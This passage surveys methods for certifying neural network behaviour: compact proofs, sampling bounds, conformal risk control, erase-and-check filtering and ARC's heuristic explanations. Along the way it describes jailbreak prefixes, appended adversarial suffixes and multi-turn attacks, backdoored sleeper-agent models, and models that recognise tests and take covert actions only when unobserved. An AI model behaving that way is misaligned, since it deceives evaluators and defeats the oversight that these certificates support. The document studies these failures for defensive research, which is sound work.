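To run in less than cubic time, C cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it takes two shortcuts that loosen the bound. It groups all the numbers that are well below the largest, because the head barely attends to them, and assumes that the worst of them is present. It also finds the worst case for the direct path and for the copying step separately, although a single input might never produce both.

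The "mean+diff trick" wins back some of the loss. Suppose that C needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can afford to vary only two variables at a time. Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g gives a valid bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of y. The trick is to average g over z, call the result ḡ(y), and move it into the first term:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] \;+\; \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

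Suppose f is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, while g is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, plus or minus 1 depending on z. Then f + g is never less than 9. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 and −1, so the bound is only −1. With the trick, the first term is 10 for either value of y and the second is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

The trick works well when g depends mostly on y, and researchers know where that is true from studying the network. In Max-of-4, it raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

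Other proofs save work by replacing a matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the matrix's largest pattern, and bounding the remainder. The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | What C relies on | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Attention to one number decides the answer | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
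| Sub-cubic | Small numbers pooled, paths treated separately | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | The same | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | Largest pattern in the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | Largest pattern in the direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank direct path, cruder error bound | The same | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The last figure guarantees about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million. The row above it uses the same approximation on the same models with about the same compute, and differs only in how it treats the remainder that the approximation leaves out. The cruder method bounds the remainder's overall size, while the better one bounds the largest gap between two entries in the same row of the remainder, and only such gaps can change which answer scores highest. A vacuous bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, since the prover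 may have bounded the remainder too crudely.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that C has to look up because the explanation does not predict them. Brute force looks up 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ values unexplained, and the shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. Shorter proofs came with more understanding but also with looser bounds, so bounds compare explanations fairly only when the proofs are about equally long. Within one family of short proofs, models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern got tighter bounds, and this closeness accounted for about 40% of the variation.

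*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Gross's aims have shifted in the same direction. He told Filan that the project began as a search for guarantees and became a way to measure interpretability, because proofs about networks are so hard to get. He also thinks the measure would be useful if AI systems take over interpretability research, because people can grade a proof by its length and bound, whereas it is hard to know how far to trust an AI's description of what a neuron does.

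### Structureless noise

Gross and colleagues single out one obstacle to going further, which they call structureless noise. A trained network contains many small terms that seem to do nothing and follow no known pattern. In practice they mostly cancel. Suppose there are 10,000 independent errors of size 0.001, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about

$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.001 = 0.1$$

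A proof has to allow for the possibility that all 10,000 noise terms, each of size 0.001, have the same sign and add up to 10. If the correct answer leads by 1, the proof fails even though the noise is harmless in practice.

Even Max-of-4 has this problem. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the number attended to. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked almost random. Their product is small, but when C bounds each remainder separately and allows for the worst possible combination, the limit on the product is orders of magnitude too large and the bound on accuracy becomes trivial.

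When Filan asked why C should not simply multiply the matrices and inspect the result, Gross agreed that the multiplication would be computationally feasible, even in large models. The difficulty arises when a nonlinear step, such as an MLP's, comes between the matrices. C then has to account for the different ways the nonlinearity could act, and the work approaches that of running the model on every input.

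Even checking that noise is harmless can take a lot of computation. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so features stored along them barely interfere. To confirm this for a particular set of vectors, a program has to compare every pair, and Gross says that a much faster check would require solving open problems in computer science. He hopes that further training can suppress noise that has no function. This would not work for interference from circuits that do useful work elsewhere, so he suggests rearranging the network to make those overlaps systematic, with a provable limit.

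Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. The paper is less optimistic, and speculates that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could understand for why errors don't build up across layers. The two positions are compatible if researchers can change the network. If they can't, the problem the paper describes would, if the speculation is correct, be a serious obstacle to scaling up proofs. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, is working on estimates that don't require proof.

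### Modular addition

Max-of-4 has no MLP, and MLPs are much of what makes language models hard to analyse. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer that has one. It adds two numbers modulo 59, like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The attention is fixed and treats both numbers equally, so the nonlinear computation happens in the MLP, which has 512 neurons. Other researchers had already described what goes into this MLP and what comes out, but had confirmed their description by running every input.

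The network places each number on a circle, at an angle ωa for the number a, where ω is a multiple of 2π/59. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at half the angle of their sum, and the MLP has to double that angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does so by approximating an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(\omega(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

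ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The formula leaves out a scaling factor that depends on a − b. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its input weights set a value of φ, and its output weights set an angle almost exactly twice that value, as the formula requires.

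With this explanation, C can bound the MLP's error without running any inputs. The bound concerns only the nonlinear part of ReLU, since C can handle the linear part exactly. The curve's slope is at most 2, so within each rectangle the curve can differ from the neuron's value by at most twice the distance from φ. Summing these limits over all neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The work grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible tokens, whereas the work for brute force grows with the number of neurons times the number of inputs.

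The bound is valid but loose. The mainline model uses four frequencies, or values of ω, for which Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error. The actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05. Any bound below 1 counts as non-vacuous here, which is a weak standard. They found the same mechanism in most of a further 150 models, and where it was clearly present, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. These bounds limit how far the MLP's output can differ from the integral, but they do not certify how often the model adds correctly. A computer can check that directly because there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers.

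Much of the gap arises because some rectangles overshoot the curve and their neighbours undershoot it, so their errors cancel. Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for this cancellation with little computation. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck on shortening a proof, he found a part of the network that he had wrongly thought he understood. In this case he knows where the rectangles are but cannot explain why that arrangement approximates the integral so well.

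Researchers had treated this family of networks as well understood for more than a year, but the earlier account wrongly implied that this network's scores would be weak for certain pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer for exactly those pairs.

### Group operations

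*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability* (Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, 2024) extended compact proofs to networks that learn group operations. A group is a set whose members can be combined, and the combinations undone, according to fixed rules. Addition modulo 59 is one example, and the rotations and reflections of a square are another.

As Gross described it to Filan, the proof starts from an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly. A symmetry argument shows that this network always gives the right answer, and a cheap calculation gives the margin m by which the right answer wins. C then bounds how far the scores of the real network can differ from those of the idealised one. If no score differs by more than δ, the real network must also be right whenever

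$$m > 2\delta$$

because at worst the correct answer loses δ and its closest rival gains δ. Nearly all the computation goes into finding δ. The elegant part of the explanation costs almost nothing to check, and most of the proof deals with small differences that nobody finds interesting.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) summarizes the main finding that a more detailed explanation of the same networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This supports the idea that bounds can measure understanding. Gross also reports that the methods for handling errors in Max-of-4 worked without change for modular addition and groups, and he expects them to work for any network built on matrix multiplication. The explanations transferred less easily, and people had to find each one by hand.

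### Proofs from crosscoders

Handcrafting a proof for every task a language model performs would be infeasible. Gross proposes using a crosscoder to avoid this. This replacement network takes the activations of many layers as input, computes a single sparse list of features u, and reconstructs each layer's activations from that list. Because the layers share these features, one general procedure could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it approximates.

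The property is the model's average loss on some dataset, meaning how badly it predicts the text. The recipe has three steps:

1. Run the dataset through the model and the crosscoder, and store which features are active on each token and how strongly. The stored list becomes part of the proof, and the cost of producing it does not count towards the proof's length.
2. Calculate the loss as if the crosscoder were perfect, by reconstructing the last layer from the stored features.
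3. Bound how far the crosscoder's reconstruction can be from the real activations.

The third step proceeds layer by layer. Let εˡ be the limit on the error at layer l, fˡ the function that the layer computes, Kˡ the most by which it can magnify a difference in its input, and Wˡu the crosscoder's reconstruction. Then it is enough to take

$$\varepsilon^{l} = K^{l}\varepsilon^{l-1} + \lVert f^{l}(W^{l-1}u) - W^{l}u \rVert$$

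The first term carries earlier errors forward, and they multiply from layer to layer as in Andric's theorem. The second measures whether the crosscoder's reconstructions of neighbouring layers agree. Calculating it for each token would amount to rerunning the model on the whole dataset, so the recipe runs each feature through the layer once and adds up the effects.

That shortcut is exact only if features do not interact, and in an MLP they do. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Applying ReLU to each contribution and adding the results gives 3, but applying it to their sum gives 1. The proof therefore assumes that each neuron responds only to the feature with the largest effect on it, and treats the contributions of all the others as error.

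*Interactions between crosscoder features* tests this assumption on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for only about 30% of the combined size of the features' inputs to a neuron, so the proof would have to treat most of the input as error. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in the middle layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. At a share of 80%, however, the crosscoder had lost half its original fidelity in that layer, despite the modest rise in reconstruction error.

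The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer, but reports that the errors are too large for a useful bound on the full network. It gives an explicit formula for interactions only in MLP layers. Even a successful proof would certify average loss on a fixed dataset and would not establish how the model behaves on other prompts. Without a proof, the measure of interaction might still help auditors notice sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In early experiments, the features of such models interacted significantly.

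It is also unclear how much computation the recipe would save. Gross estimates that checking interactions takes about one run of the model for each pair of features, plus a pass over the dataset that takes less computation. The story model's crosscoder has 1,536 features, so it would need about 2.4 million runs (1,536 squared). A crosscoder with a million features would need about a trillion. Gross told Filan that he had not yet worked out whether the method would beat brute force.

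### Where Gross expects proofs to work

Gross does not expect compact proofs about large models in their deployed form. He thinks the most one could do is run the model on a dataset and skip near-duplicates, such as prompts that differ only in the capitalisation of a word. In his view, almost any more ambitious explanation would make the bound vacuous.

Part of the reason is that interpretability researchers often choose to explain a small part of a network on a small sample of data. Checking such an explanation can take about as much computation as running the model on the sample. For a proof to become much shorter, the explanation has to cover most of the network, including its nonlinear steps, on most of the data. It also has to rule out anything in the network that would prevent the behavior. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes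 of growth, but a proof that the person will grow would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses.

He told Filan that for high-stakes uses he would rather keep the language model out of the critical part of the system. A general model could write a smaller program for the job, and people could then require a proof about that program.

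## The case for statistical bounds from behaviour alone

The difficulties that Gross describes do not affect sampling. A tester can draw prompts at random, collect a model's replies and count the bad ones, and the statistics are the same for a one-layer toy model as for a frontier model. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for treating the model as a black box. Existing verification tools for neural networks are too imprecise to give conclusive results at the size of a language model. They also need the weights, which outsiders do not have for a closed model such as GPT-4.

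Chaudhary and colleagues also reject the goal of certifying that a model never gives a biased reply, because any model will give one to some of the many possible prompts. On this view, a certificate should bound how often a model fails, which does not require knowing why it fails.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts in some distribution, and a tester draws n prompts independently. The chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

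$$(1-\bar p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3/n approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, or 35 days at one test per second. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of tests to only about 4.6 million, whereas certifying a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

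A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At that rate, every billion queries would produce roughly a thousand failures.

The 95% describes the procedure. If testers used it on many models, in the long run the limit would be too low for at most 5% of them. This guarantee no longer holds if a developer fixes the failures and reruns the same prompts, because the developer has fitted the model to the test.

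When some tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in n tests is

$$B(k) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\;p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the tester sees x failures and wants confidence 1 − α. The lower limit is the rate p at which x or more failures would have probability α/2, so B(x) to B(n) add up to α/2. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have that probability, so B(0) to B(x) add up to α/2. For 50 tests at 95% confidence, no failures give an interval from 0 to 7.1%, one failure gives 0.05% to 10.6%, and two give 0.5% to 13.7%. The 7.1% limit is higher than the 5.8% from the simpler formula because the interval splits its 5% error allowance between its two ends. A single failure also means that a strict claim needs many more tests. For a one-sided limit of one in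 a million, the tester would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

When failures are rare, sampling usually leaves the lower limit on their probability at zero. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.4, sampling produced no harmful replies and left an upper limit of 10% on the chance of one. They then used the same budget to search the tree of possible replies and added up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they found. This proved that the chance of a harmful reply is at least 1.3 in a million. They guided the search with a direction in the model's activation space that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. A badly chosen direction would waste the search but could not make the bound false, just as a mistaken explanation cannot make a compact proof false. However,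 a safety certificate needs an upper limit, and the upper limit here is still about 75,000 times the proven minimum.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson interval to certify bias. In each test, the model receives prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as a man and a woman in the same profession, and a detector checks whether the replies treat the groups differently. The researchers put a randomly generated prefix in front of both prompts to turn a single pair into a distribution. Some prefixes were random tokens, and others combined and altered known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. For each kind of prefix, they drew 50 samples for each of 250 prompt pairs about professions and 48 about racial stereotypes. Most certificates took a minute or two.

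The table shows results for the profession prompts, with the interval averaged over all 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Certified interval, altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

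The result for GPT-4 is the best argument for certifying a distribution instead of running a fixed benchmark. The model seemed almost free of bias both without a prefix and with the original jailbreak, but variations on that jailbreak often drew biased replies. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about as good as 50 samples allow. Even 50 unbiased replies out of 50 would put the lower limit at only 93%, so the model's bias could be far rarer than the interval suggests. The detector also adds error, because it agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, and drawing more samples would not correct that.

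Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the approach to whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they generated 100 milder, related questions. They linked questions with similar meanings and sampled conversations, in most cases by moving from one linked question to the next. In an adaptive version, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and further from it if the model refuses. GPT-4o judged whether any reply in the conversation revealed what the attacker wanted. Each certificate is based on 50 conversations.

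The results differed clearly between models. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with questions drawn at random and sometimes preceded by a jailbreak, the median interval for the chance of a catastrophic reply was 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons, it was 0.1% to 10.6%. But Claude's results on cybercrime depended heavily on how the researchers sampled the conversations. The interval was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and 19.5% to 46.7% with adaptive ones. Two certificates of this kind are therefore comparable only if they cover the same distribution of conversations.

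With so few samples, such certificates can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Amazon's Nova Premier had a median of no failures in 50 conversations on cybercrime under two of the four distributions, which is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 7.1%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each goal and distribution. That is feasible, but a limit of one in a million would take 3.7 million.

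### Forecasting failures rarer than the tests can show

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the sampling bound still allows about 300 failures in the next 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues try to improve on this bound by using each query's chance of producing a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. Counting failures loses this information, because two queries can both get safe replies even though one has a 1% chance of a harmful reply and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. Testers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many replies, or calculate it from the model's token probabilities if they are looking for one particular reply.

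*BEAVER* (2025) also separates the choice of prompt from the randomness of the reply. For each sampled prompt, its verifier computes limits on the chance of a violation, with no sampling error. It then uses a Clopper-Pearson interval to bound the share of prompts it classes as risky. This gives a stronger result for each prompt, but the bound on the share of risky prompts still shrinks only with the number of prompts sampled. Jones and colleagues go beyond this limitation by making an assumption about the tail of the distribution, meaning the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

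They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with p. They then assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the point that only one query in n exceeds:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

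Converting ψₙ back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. If p is the elicitation probability, −ln p has fallen by a third for a tenfold increase in queries. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. These forecasts could come from a test in which all 1,000 queries drew safe replies.

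The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude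 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny because the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%. Forecasts this accurate would help a developer decide where to look for problems, but they are too unreliable for a certificate.

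The method produces a forecast without a confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested it only on deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test set. The assumption about the tail would fail for a model with a backdoor, where one rare phrase makes a harmful reply almost certain and the probability is far lower for every other query. If the test set doesn't include that phrase, the ten highest scores won't reflect the backdoor. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of such failures from the weights instead.

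### Conformal methods

The bounds above measure a model as it is. Conformal methods adjust the system around a model until its error rate meets a chosen target. The basic version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of answers instead of one:

1. Choose a score that is higher when an answer looks less suitable, such as the model's own uncertainty about it.
2. Collect n calibration examples with known acceptable answers, and calculate the score of the acceptable answer in each.
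3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the tolerated rate of misses.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, the score of its acceptable answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the sets it returns may be too large to be useful.

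*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes the version for text generation, which builds a set of candidate replies with a guaranteed chance of including an acceptable one. This is the wrong kind of guarantee for safety, because the set may also contain a dangerous reply.

Conformal risk control is more useful here because it can limit any loss between 0 and 1 that does not increase as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose that a system splits each reply into separate claims and deletes those with a confidence score below λ. The loss L(λ) could be 1 if a false claim remains and 0 otherwise. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to hallucinations in medical summaries, gives the rule: choose the smallest λ for which

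$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next example is then at most the target, α. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 5%, the rule accepts a setting that leaves a false claim in at most 49 of those examples.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next, unseen example as a failure. Suppose someone knew the losses on all n + 1 examples and chose the least cautious setting whose average loss was at most α. The next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would also be at most α. Because the formula counts that example as a failure, the rule always gives a setting at least as cautious as this one.

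The loss can measure harm directly. *CORA* (2026) limits the rate of harmful actions among those that a phone-operating agent carries out, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) lists safety violations and factual errors among the losses its method can handle. In both cases someone has to label the calibration data, and bounding rare failures still takes just as many examples. Even if none of the n calibration examples fails, the bound is 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million takes 999,999 labelled examples with no failures.

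The guarantee is an average over random draws of the calibration set and the next example, so it does not apply to each answer. If 10% of the questions concern drug doses, and the system gets half of those wrong and everything else right, it meets a 5% error target even though a patient asking about a dose faces a 50% chance of error. An unlucky calibration set can also leave the true error rate above the target. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from models that read images and text, guards against this by requiring an upper confidence limit on the error to meet the target. With high probability, the chosen setting then keeps the error below the target, though still only on average over questions.

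These bounds depend on exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as the condition that the joint distribution of the calibration and test observations stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this condition. It fails when a hospital's patients differ from those in the calibration data, or when a user rewords a question after each refusal.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested how often such certificates are possible. The experiments used six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets covering tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The system answered only when a reliability score passed a threshold, and the certificate had to limit the average error among its answers with 90% confidence. Kotte tried 716 combinations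 of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the best of three statistical bounds certified only 80.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the failures. If a model's average error is μ and the target α is lower, the system can reach the target only by declining to answer. Even a perfect reliability score would require it to decline at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the questions. On one set of factual questions, the models' error averaged 80%, so a 10% target meant declining at least 78% of them. No statistical method can avoid this cost. And when Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another whose base error was above the target, the system missed its target in 14 of 16 cases.

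### A guarantee about a filter

A bound for randomly drawn prompts offers little protection against an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) presents erase-and-check, which deals with some attackers without analysing the model. The method certifies a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model.

Erase-and-check defends against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safeguard. Let P be a prompt that the filter recognises as harmful, and let the attacker append a string s of at most d tokens. Erase-and-check deletes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the method blocks the prompt. One of the versions checked is P itself, so there is a worst-case guarantee that no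 appended string of up to d tokens can get P past the safeguard.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on a standard set of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a smaller classifier trained for the task, reached 100%. The drawback is that the filter has more chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

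The amount of checking depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. The last column of the table gives approximate numbers for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

| Attack | Growth in checks | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added at the end | d | 21 |
| One block inserted anywhere | nd | 2,000 |
| Tokens scattered anywhere | nᵈ | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Defending against scattered tokens is infeasible at this length, although Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack of that kind. They also tested variants that need less computation. One checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of the attack prompts in their tests, but it has no guarantee.

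Erase-and-check does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, because no deletion restores the original. It also does not cover additions longer than d, or harmful prompts that the filter misses even with nothing added. Conversations present a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it in the middle of a longer exchange. An attacker can also spread a request over several questions that each look innocent.

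### Models that recognise tests

Sampling bounds, conformal methods and tail forecasts all fail if a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. A model could not recognise tests drawn at random from real use, so this failure requires a difference between the test distribution and the real one. But the difference may be something no tester noticed, such as an implausible company name or an unusually tidy file system.

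*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reports evidence of this problem. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions in their evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

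A simple model shows how much a statistical bound can lose. Suppose that a model misbehaves on a fraction q of the prompts it takes to be real and never on those it takes to be tests. If it mistakes a fraction r of the tests for real use, the tester observes a failure rate of only rq. After n clean tests, the 95% bound is

$$rq \le \frac{3}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \le \frac{3}{rn}$$

With three million clean tests and r = 1%, the limit on q rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, r is zero and the tests give no limit. Nobody knows r for a given model. A model's written reasoning can help to estimate r, but the model may recognise a test without writing that down. People who would otherwise rely on behaviour alone therefore have a reason to look at a model's internals.

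Testers could instead take their samples from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests, records of past queries and continuous monitoring after release. If a company grades a random sample of the replies that real users received, there is no test for the model to detect. But any failures in that sample have already reached users, which is unacceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic. Replaying old prompts to a new model before its release avoids this, but it works poorly for agents because the tester has to simulate every website and program that the agent contacts. Past use also cannot reveal behaviour that begins only after a future event, as in the date-triggered model that Hubinger and colleagues trained.

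Erase-and-check avoids the problem because its guarantee covers the filter's decisions, which don't depend on whether the guarded model detects that it is being tested. But the filter screens only prompts, so a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use could still do harm in response to a prompt that the filter correctly let through.

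## The case for mechanistic estimates instead of proofs

A model that recognises tests can change its behaviour during them, but its weights stay the same. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate from the weights how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if no test has ever produced one. Proofs also start from the weights. ARC funded the proofs about Max-of-4 but found the results discouraging. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long term because the notion of proof is too strict.

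A proof must put a worst-case limit on every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour in question. The limits could be tighter if someone proved that these interactions followed no pattern, but a lack of pattern is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that zeros make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, although there is no known reason to doubt it. ARC proposes to assume that there is no pattern until someone finds one.

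### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn the habit into a method. They treat two quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out how they are related, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially this form.

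ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so if the brackets were independent, the circuit would be true 1/16 of the time. But both brackets use x₂, so the circuit is true exactly when all three inputs are, which happens 1/8 of the time. Pointing out the shared input therefore justifies raising the estimate from 1/16 to 1/8.

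ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Newly discovered structure can overturn its conclusion, which cannot happen with a correct proof. But structureless noise is easy to handle in a heuristic explanation, because one can presume that the small errors are independent and mostly cancel.

Interpretability researchers already rely on the same presumption. When they find suitable weights between a neuron that detects curves and a similar neuron in a later layer, they conclude that the first helps activate the second. A proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers assume no such neuron exists because nobody has found one.

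Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the Max-of-4 network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The cubic proof certified an accuracy of 95.31% on average, while the true average was 99.92%. ARC reports that the heuristic estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, though its post gives no figures. The presumption of independence evidently caused little error in this case. But for a network too large to check exhaustively, nobody would know how far off the estimate was.

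Christiano and colleagues leave one main problem open, which is to find a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes in arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess. It should accept every argument that seems intuitively valid and reject spurious ones. If there were no rule for telling them apart, a developer who wanted a low estimate of risk could present only the arguments that lower it.

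### Surprise accounting

ARC has also proposed a way to measure how much a heuristic explanation explains. The unit is the bit, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The measure adds two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the things the explanation has to specify and is similar to the length of a proof. The second term is similar to the looseness of a bound. Both are in bits, so researchers can add them and compare explanations by the total.

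ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each read all eight inputs and have seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

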